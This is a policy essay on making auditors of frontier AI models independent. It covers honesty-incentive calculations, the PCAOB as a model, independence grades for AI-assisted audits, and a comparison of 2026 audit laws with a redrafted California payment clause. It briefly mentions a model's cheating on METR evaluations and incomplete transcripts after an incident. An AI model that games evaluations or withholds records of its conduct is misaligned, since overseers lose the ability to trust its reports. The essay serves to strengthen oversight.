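An auditor that shades a report gains g, which may be a renewed contract or the cost of the tests it skipped. Let p be the chance of a back-check, d the chance that a back-check reveals the shading, and L what the auditor then loses in fines, damages and future business. Its expected profit from shading is g − p × d × L, so honesty pays when

p × d × L > g

If p is 20%, as in Gujarat, and back-checks never fail, the loss must be more than five times the gain.

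Back-checks of AI risk will fail much more often than back-checks of a chimney. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored cheating, so a second evaluator who got a different figure would have trouble proving that the first had deliberately skewed its result. The table shows what happens as d falls for the audit firm that would lose $400,000 in expected profit by reporting honestly. The last column assumes that the firm can lose at most $3 million before it goes bankrupt.

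| Chance that a back-check reveals shading (d) | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain (p = 20%) | Loss needed for a $400,000 gain | Back-check rate needed if the firm can lose only $3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | $2m | 13% |
| 50% | 10 | $4m | 27% |
| 25% | 20 | $8m | 53% |
| 10% | 50 | $20m | Over 100%, so impossible |

Back-checkers also make mistakes. If a back-check wrongly condemns an honest auditor with probability f, honesty carries a risk too, and the condition becomes

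p × (d − f) × L > g

If a fifth of audits are re-checked, and re-checks fault 50% of dishonest audits and 20% of honest ones, the penalty must be about 17 times the gain from dishonesty to deter it. Ten times would be enough if re-checks never faulted honest audits. If they fault honest audits as often as dishonest ones, no penalty works, and a heavy one only drives honest auditors out of the market. Punishing a pattern of errors is therefore safer than punishing a single disagreement.

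When measurement is this weak, it makes more sense to reduce g and raise d than to keep increasing the fine. Assigning auditors removes the part of g that comes from renewal. Keeping a copy of the exact model the auditor tested, along with its settings and scoring rules, raises d because a checker can repeat the test. In a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which Duflo and colleagues cite, the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. An overseer could similarly give an auditor a model with a known flaw, provided the developer cooperates and does not warn the auditor.

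Higher fees help only if auditors' work is also checked. They give an auditor more to lose, but that does not matter if the auditor is unlikely to be caught. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Lawsuits are a weak deterrent to poor audits when disasters are rare, because a missed flaw will probably never cause harm. If the chance of harm is 1%, and a victim who sues has a 50% chance of winning, damages must exceed 200 times the auditor's gain to deter her. This calculation also doesn't cover an auditor who is sincerely lenient, though a back-check can at least show her that she was wrong.

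### How the United States inspects its auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers the auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget each year.

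Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory levy. According to the SEC (2026), the levy raises $306.0 million of the PCAOB's $362.1 million budget for 2026: $280.3 million from listed companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers. Audit firms do not pay the levy, so a firm cannot punish its inspectors by withholding money. The firms' clients pay it, but no single company can refuse.

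The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and a few at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. The main published figure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates:

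| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US members of global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

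A company's accounts can be right even when the audit was deficient. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. CAQ represents the audit profession, which has an interest in playing down deficiencies, and companies correct only the errors that somebody finds. The distinction still matters for AI, where an overseer needs some file inspections to test whether an auditor did enough work and some back-checks, since only those test whether the auditor's answer was right.

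### Whether the auditors improved or the inspectors relaxed

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer doubts that the Big Four improved so much in a year. Their deficiency rate fell to 8%, while continuing the earlier trend would have given 14% to 17%. He puts the odds of a fall this large by chance at 1 in 14,000.

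Kramer also finds the timing odd. The PCAOB dated all four firms' previous reports on the same day, but gave the latest ones dates ranging from 21 May to 22 July 2026. A firm has 30 days to contest draft findings before the board, and can then ask the SEC to review them. Kramer suspects the board removed findings its staff had proposed, though he acknowledges that this is speculation.

Other evidence is mixed. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the Big Four's rate at 12% in 2020, so 8% is less extraordinary than it looks next to the 26% in 2022 and 2023. Smaller US firms, which have much less political influence, also improved. But there was no similar fall in Canada, where the regulator found significant problems in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025 and 24% in 2024 (CPAB, 2026). Kramer's odds rule out luck but not a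 change in which audits the inspectors chose. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman said the board was still working to identify the causes.

Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the law keeps draft findings and firms' objections secret. The PCAOB could make such disputes much easier to judge by publishing, for each firm, how many draft findings the staff, the board and the SEC each dropped. This would not require naming any client.

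### A weaker overseer

The PCAOB's political position has deteriorated. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, a further cut of about 3%. The SEC still has to approve that budget (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

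The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) reports that the PCAOB and the SEC together brought 39 cases against auditors in 2025, down from 58, and that total penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million. The average penalty per case roughly halved, from about $900,000 to under $500,000. Auditors may have behaved better, but if they did not, misconduct became less likely to be punished and the penalties became smaller, which makes the honesty condition harder to meet. The SEC has since set up its own enforcement group for auditing cases, which National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests may take over the PCAOB's leading role.

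The board is also loosening its rules. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In September it adopted a package easing the quality control standard, which the SEC approved in November. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

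The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that audit regulators should avoid excessive burdens on business and that regulation can be effective on a smaller budget. The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, and he says this could mean inspecting more audits (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). That could be efficient, but it would also let firms influence which audits inspectors choose. A designer who copies the idea should keep a random sample of inspections that firms cannot predict.

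### Who oversees the overseer

The levy protects the PCAOB from audit firms but not from the SEC, which can appoint its members, cut its budget and overturn its findings. The SEC can also remove members at will, because the Supreme Court struck down their protection against dismissal without good cause in Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB (2010). Members serve staggered terms, which normally stop one government from replacing a whole board, but these terms give little protection if the appointer can dismiss members early.

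A different concern is that former auditors may oversee their old firms. Logothetis spent forty years at EY, according to the SEC (2026). The SEC's chief accountant, who can decide firms' requests to review findings, is also a former EY partner. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28% to 5%, the sharpest fall of the Big Four. Kramer has no evidence that either man intervened, but says neither body has confirmed that the two men recused themselves from EY's case. An overseer needs people who understand auditing, so it cannot ban former auditors altogether, but it can publish who withdrew from each decision.

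Extra layers of oversight soon find few additional errors. Suppose 20 out of 100 audits are bad. An overseer that inspects a random 20% of audits will see about four of the bad ones, and if it recognises half of those, it will miss the other two. A third body that re-inspects 10% of the overseer's files with the same skill will find a missed one about once every ten rounds. The third body might still deter the overseer from going easy on auditors, but publishing more about each inspection could do the same at lower cost.

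The chain of auditors can reasonably stop at a body that publishes enough for outsiders to test its work, if no single party controls all three of its funding, appointments and findings. The PCAOB meets part of the first condition because it must publish a report on every inspection, but it does not meet the second. To divide control of such a body, a law could set its funding levy by formula, have two different institutions appoint its members, and send disputed findings to a tribunal.

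### An overseer for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with a government giving final approval to its standards. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties, so an auditor accredited to test computer security would need another endorsement to judge biological risks.

The companies' commitments do not yet specify what qualifications auditors need. In September 2026 the White House released an accord under which AI developers would bring in outside evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter requirements, but without them a developer can choose a weak auditor and still meet its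 commitment. State registration of AI auditors would give an overseer a list of firms to inspect, but would not ensure that the inspections take place.

The threat to revoke a licence is not very credible in a small market. If only three organisations can test a model's knowledge of biology, all three know that banning one would make the shortage worse. An overseer of AI auditors therefore needs smaller penalties that it is willing to use, such as charging the auditor for repeat tests, withdrawing one endorsement or suspending the lead auditor.

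Liability needs a similar balance. An auditor that could lose everything over an honest mistake might refuse to examine the riskiest models, while full immunity would remove a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. An auditor that skipped required tests would remain liable. Courts would need written standards to decide whether an auditor had followed best practices, so the standards should come before the protection.

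### Auditors that use the auditee's model

Auditors increasingly use AI to examine AI. If an auditor's model comes from the same family as the auditee's, both may miss the same faults, even if nobody has a financial conflict. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade independence from 0 to 3 on three axes:

| Grade | Principal (P): who controls the auditor | Substrate (S): what technology the two share | Evidence (E): who could have altered the records |
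|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | The same model and tools | The audited system, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version, but some of the same tools or hosting | The company that runs the system and keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Nobody after the record is made, without leaving a trace |
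| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Nobody, unless they break the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for P, but the audit gets 0 if the auditor uses the auditee's model and relies on the auditee's own account. If the auditor does not disclose which technology it used, S cannot exceed 1.

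Hiring more auditors does not help much if they make the same mistakes. The number of independent opinions that n auditors provide is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the faults that any two auditors miss. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. When ρ is 0.5, two auditors are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, five to 1.7 and ten to 1.8, and the figure never exceeds 2 however many auditors are added.

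The same correlation reduces the value of a single audit. Suppose the auditee and the auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults escape both. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% escape, and at a correlation of 1, 10% escape, the same as without the auditor.

Using a different supplier's model may not be enough to make a check independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.44. Those judges were rating text, so the figure may differ for audits. A person can repeat the most important checks without sharing any software with the model, though some faults are hard for both to find.

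Ghanem and Al-Bander also used a mathematical model, with assumed values rather than data from observed audits, to calculate how often different arrangements would find and report a fault that the auditee had missed. For the hardest types of fault, an outside firm using the auditee's model family would do so in 8.9% of cases, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and secure records.

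The model's assumptions probably understate how much it matters who pays the auditor. The model assumes that an auditor paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it finds. Gujarat's auditors, who were also paid by the firms they audited, reported only about one in eight of the particulate violations that back-checks found. Some of that shortfall came from failing to look rather than failing to report, but if auditors paid by the auditee reported only one in eight of the faults they found, changing who pays could improve reporting about eightfold, close to the model's largest gain from changing the technology (8.7-fold).

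The lowest-grade rule is a useful warning, but it hides differences between audits with the same grade. It also gives an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 a lower overall grade than an outside firm with 2 on every axis, even though the internal team does better in the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three numbers. They also point out that an unaltered record may be incomplete. The transcripts that OpenAI first gave METR after the Hugging Face incident could all have been genuine and still have left out most of what happened.

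METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agents that included the same model would score 0 for S, although human spot checks gave some protection. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an FRC review that found none of the six largest British accounting firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. An AI auditor should name the models it used for each important finding, and reproduce those findings with another supplier's model, a fixed test or a person before it signs the report.

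## Testing AI audit laws and commitments for independence

In 2025 and 2026 governments and AI companies adopted or proposed several sets of rules for outside audits of AI. Most of them call for an "independent" auditor, but few spell out what that means. Eight questions help to test them:

1. Who selects the auditor?
2. Who pays?
3. Which ties between the auditor and the auditee do the rules bar?
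4. What access does the auditor have a right to?
5. Who sees the report?
6. What does the public get to read?
7. Who checks the auditor's work?
8. What happens after a bad finding?

It also matters whether the rules bind anyone, when they start and whether developers have to get an audit at all.

### California's two laws

California's SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed, which contradicts the state's record.

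The confusion may have arisen because the bill changed so much. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) at first gave developers certified by a private body a full defence against lawsuits over harm. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is only relevant evidence.

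SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, so no developer has to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one can pay it "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they should not make the final decision on the standards because their employers will be audited.

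Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It covers anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029 such auditors must register with the agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets these limits on their ties to auditees:

- An auditor cannot take a job if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
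- It cannot evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the auditee.
- Its staff cannot seek or accept a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit.
- It cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor can start negotiating a job with the company the day after she finishes the audit. The law also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

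Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the IVO criteria and until 1 December 2027 to set up the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). A law-firm summary published by Mondaq gives both May and December as dates for the registry. Unregistered auditors can still work until 2029.

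The order also asked for ideas for stronger laws, including a requirement for frontier developers to have an IVO working on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The agency's recommendations came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would get sufficient access to models and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

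CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a recommendation that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself instead of letting AI companies hire them, which would deal with the auditors' biggest conflict of interest. None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra's promise of quick action was about incident reporting and shutdown powers.

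### Illinois, Connecticut, Congress, Europe and the White House

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill, does not say who chooses or pays the auditor, so anyone relying on an Illinois audit should check that first.

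Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. A company certified by one would be better placed in court but could still lose. These details come from AI Frontiers, which made a mistake about SB 813, so they are worth checking against the statute. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license IVOs.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. The IVO would have to judge whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports these audits but has not endorsed the whole bill. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass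 it before the session ends in January 2027.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test any model that may pose systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could reward a half-hearted search, because a developer that offers poor terms is more likely to find nobody.

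The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these instruments. National Law Review points out that it creates no legal duty or penalty, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. It describes four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed.

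### The answers side by side

| Question | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act | EU Code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does it bind?** | Yes, auditors | Yes, the agency and IVOs | Yes, large frontier developers | It is law, but certification is voluntary | No, it is a bill | No, but the AI Act does | No |
| **When does it start?** | Registry by December 2027; registration compulsory from 2029 | January 2027; criteria by May 2027 | Audits from 2028 | Enacted in spring 2026 | If Congress passes it | August 2025 | September 2026 |
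| **Is an audit required?** | No | No | Yes, every year | No | Yes, for the largest developers | Signatories agree to one, with exceptions | Only as a pledge |
| **Who selects?** | Auditee, by default | Auditee, by default | Unclear | Usually the developer | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer, by default |
| **Who pays?** | Auditee may | Auditee may | Unclear | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Unclear | Developer, by default |
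| **Which ties are barred?** | Conflicting interests, own work, some recent jobs | Pay tied to results; control by the auditee | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Evaluator must be independent | None named |
| **What access is guaranteed?** | None, but the report lists gaps | None | Some | Unclear | Unclear | Enough for the tests | None |
| **Who sees the report?** | Auditee | No rule | Unclear | Unclear | Federal overseers | EU's AI Office | Board committee |
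| **What is public?** | Auditor's registration details | IVO criteria | Audit results, under the Act's rules | Unclear | Developer's reports on its models | Summaries, where needed | Nothing required |
| **Who checks the auditor?** | State agency, after a complaint | State agency | Unclear | State department approves it | Licensing authority | Unclear | Nobody |
| **What follows a bad finding?** | Auditor suggests fixes | No rule | Unclear | No certificate, so less help in court | Unclear | EU can demand changes | Board committee oversees fixes |

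### The developer still picks and pays

None of these laws and commitments clearly stops the developer from choosing its auditor. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the verdict, but a developer can still reward a lenient IVO by hiring it again. Even evaluators that decline fees face this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them.

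The state's power to end an IVO's designation gives some protection, because an IVO that is lenient with one client could lose all its business under the scheme. But the agency has to discover the leniency first, and SB 813 does not require IVOs to send the agency their audit reports. Their annual reports to the agency and the Legislature cover their methods, governance and funding.

If the accord's board committee hired the auditor itself, the auditor would depend less on the managers whose work it judges. The IMF's evaluation office similarly answers to the Fund's board. But a company's directors may also want a profitable model released on time, and the accord only requires the committee to oversee the reports and the repairs.

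### Private reports and repeated audits

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the auditee and nobody else. The report must include the results, the evidence, any gaps in access and suggested fixes, and the auditor must keep it for ten years. The report helps a company that wants to fix its problems, but a company that would rather hide them can ignore the report and not share it.

It can also hire another auditor and try again. If each auditor has a chance q of missing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of k auditors misses it is

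1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 20%, a developer that commissions three audits has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report, and five audits raise the chance to 67%. The true figures would be lower if auditors tend to miss the same faults. A limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so three would cost at most $1.8 million.

A simple remedy is to make auditors register each audit with the state before they start, and later record whether they finished it and what they concluded. The register could show, without revealing trade secrets, that a developer had commissioned three audits and published one. Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason.

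SB 813 makes private audits more useful to developers in court. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant but not decisive. A developer might therefore benefit from an audit whatever the auditor found. But victims' lawyers could ask to see the report, so a bad one might hurt the developer. That makes the law fairer to victims, but it also gives a developer that expects bad findings a reason not to order an audit.

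### Complaints from people who have not read the report

California's registry relies on complaints. The agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation of AB 1405, and may remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the violation. The law does not require routine inspections or back-checks. If an auditor shows a lenient report only to the auditee, the auditee has no reason to complain and no other outsider has the evidence to do so.

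AB 1405 forbids auditors to stop their own employees from reporting violations or to punish them for it. This protection is valuable, but it depends on an employee noticing the problem and being willing to risk her career. Licensed accountants follow their profession's rules instead of some of the Act's, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

The agency could fix part of this without a new law, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards and any regulations it reasonably needs to carry out the Act. It could probably require auditors to file a list of their audits and clients. It is less certain that it could also demand full reports or conduct random inspections, so it would be safer for the Legislature to grant those powers explicitly.

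### Checking the controls or the model

AB 1405 and the accord both focus on a company's controls. A company that promises to run two weak tests before each release, and runs them, could pass such an audit even if the model is dangerous. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined an audit as a check on whether a model met the minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. Another draft also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 813's final definition covers only internal controls, although IVOs must still have expertise in assessing a model's risks.

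Starting with controls makes sense because auditors can already check whether a company kept its promises, but they have no settled standard for how safe a model should be. California's earlier law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that they design themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which detailed rules would work, and concludes that California will need stronger evaluation and assessment.

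The narrower definition also affects who has to register. Someone who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon is assessing the model, and may fall outside AB 1405 unless the test is part of a check on the company's legal compliance. The evaluators whose findings matter most to the public could then be exempt from the Act's conflict-of-interest rules.

The FRONTIER Act sets a better test, because its IVOs would judge whether a developer's protocols are good enough as well as whether the developer follows them. This requires more judgement, which leaves more room for a sympathetic auditor to give the developer the benefit of the doubt. The choice of auditor therefore matters more under the Act than under a law that only requires auditors to check whether developers keep their written promises.

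### The case for competing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls private governance and likens to bank supervision. He now works at OpenAI, according to Ziosi's list of advisers. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill.

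They argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. They therefore propose that the state decide what level of safety it wants and let private verifiers work out how to test for it. Verifiers would compete to develop better tests, and the state would withdraw the licence of any verifier that failed to meet its goals.

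The argument for using private expertise is strong. Government agencies struggle to hire enough technical staff, and a verifier that specialises in one kind of risk can update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. Several verifiers may also catch faults that a single official laboratory would miss, provided they do not all use the same methods.

The argument for letting developers choose among the verifiers is weaker. In Fathom's own *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients cannot tell which evaluators are competent. If so, competition will do little to reward competence. Clients can still compare evaluators on price, speed and agreeableness, and an evaluator can improve on all three by doing less work.

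Fathom proposes building a profession with accreditation, rules on independence, common standards and clear liability. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, argues that accreditors should oversee auditors because people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". Accreditation would help clients avoid incompetent evaluators, but it would do less about lenient ones.

AI Frontiers expects developers to favour lenient verifiers for the same reason other auditees have. The Gujarat experiment supports this view, although it changed more than the choice of auditor. India's polluting factories also differ from AI companies in many ways. A frontier developer that fears lawsuits or theft of its model may want a strict audit of at least some risks.

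The threat of losing a licence works best when bad verification produces visible failures. If a verifier misses a fault that leaks customers' data every few months, the state will find out. But if a verifier's leniency doubles a client's annual risk of catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the state could expect to wait 50 years for a catastrophe, and a single one would not show whether the verifier or bad luck was to blame.

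The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a state could license competing private verifiers and still assign them, giving more work to those whose findings hold up best when someone repeats their tests. Verifiers would still have a reason to innovate without having a reason to please developers. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's November recommendations, which suggest that the state consider assigning auditors.

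Supporters of letting developers choose their own verifiers are right that assignment has drawbacks. A developer may know which verifier best understands an unusual model when an official does not. Fixed fees also remove some of the pressure to find cheaper ways of testing. Nobody has measured these losses or the harm from leniency for AI, so it is unclear which is larger.

### Evidence that would decide between them

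The best test would be a trial in which a state randomly assigns verifiers to some developers and lets the others choose their own. To compare the verifiers' accuracy, the state would arrange with each developer to plant known flaws in a copy of the model or in its safety records. The verifiers must not know which flaws are planted, or they could report those and ignore the rest.

For a standard trial, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of planted flaws needed in each group is about

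n = 7.85 × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₁ − m₂)²

Here m₁ is the share of flaws that chosen verifiers miss, and m₂ is the share that assigned ones miss. If m₁ is 40% and m₂ is 20%, each group needs 79 flaws, which ten audits with eight flaws each would cover.

The real number would be higher because a careless verifier is likely to miss several flaws in the same audit, so each audit provides less information. If the correlation between misses is 0.2, each group needs 24 audits. That is more than the few frontier developers could supply in a year or two, so the trial would have to include smaller AI companies. Connecticut's pilot could be a good place for the trial if enough companies take part.

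A state could gather evidence more cheaply by recording each verifier's verdict and whether the developer hired that verifier again. If 90% of verifiers kept their client after a favourable report and 88% did after an unfavourable one, fears that developers shop for lenient verifiers would look exaggerated. If only 50% kept their client after an unfavourable report, that would support those fears, although a badly run company might both get bad reports and change suppliers often.

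Annual audits in Illinois could start to provide these figures in 2029, when developers choose their second auditors, if the published results include the auditor's name and verdict. But with perhaps six developers, five years would give only 30 decisions. Renewal rates would also miss verifiers that never deliver bad news because they soften their reports in advance. The planted flaws would expose those verifiers, which makes the trial worth its higher cost.

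### Redrafting SB 813's payment clause

SB 813's weakest clause for independence is the one on payment. It lets an IVO "accept payment from a party being assessed" at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. That leaves the developer free to decide who gets the next contract. A stronger version would read:

> An IVO may carry out an assessment under this chapter only if the agency has assigned it. The agency shall draw the IVO by lot from those it has designated for that kind of risk, for a term of two years. The agency shall set the fee before the draw and add a charge to cover its own costs. The assessed party shall pay the agency, which shall pay the IVO whatever the result. The party may object to an IVO only because of a conflict of interest or a security risk, and the agency shall rule on the objection. The IVO shall send its full report to the party and the agency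 on the same day. Only an assessment that meets these conditions counts as an audit in court under this chapter.

The last sentence gives developers a reason to accept an IVO they did not choose. They could still hire anyone for private advice, but they could not use SB 813 to present that work in court as an independent audit. SB 813 also directs the agency to accept audits that companies commissioned for other purposes, but only if those audits meet its requirements, so developers could not use that provision to avoid the draw.

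The administrative cost would be modest. Suppose the agency arranges five audits a year at $1 million each, spends $400,000 on staff and pays $500,000 to have one audit repeated. The extra $900,000 adds $180,000, or 18%, to the price of each audit. The agency would need explicit authority to charge this because the final version of SB 813 dropped an earlier provision for fees. California's November recommendations propose a surcharge on auditors' fees, but would spend it on CalCompute, a public computing service. It would be better to spend the surcharge on repeat audits first.

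The larger drawback is that some developers would stop getting audits under SB 813, because the audits are optional. Suppose IVOs that developers choose report 40% of serious faults and assigned ones report 80%. The new clause would then reveal more faults only if more than half of the developers stayed. Those with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, and if the developers who leave have twice as many faults each as those who stay, more than two thirds would have to stay. California could avoid this loss by making audits compulsory, as the November recommendations propose, but developers would then have to pay for audits they may not want from auditors they did not choose.
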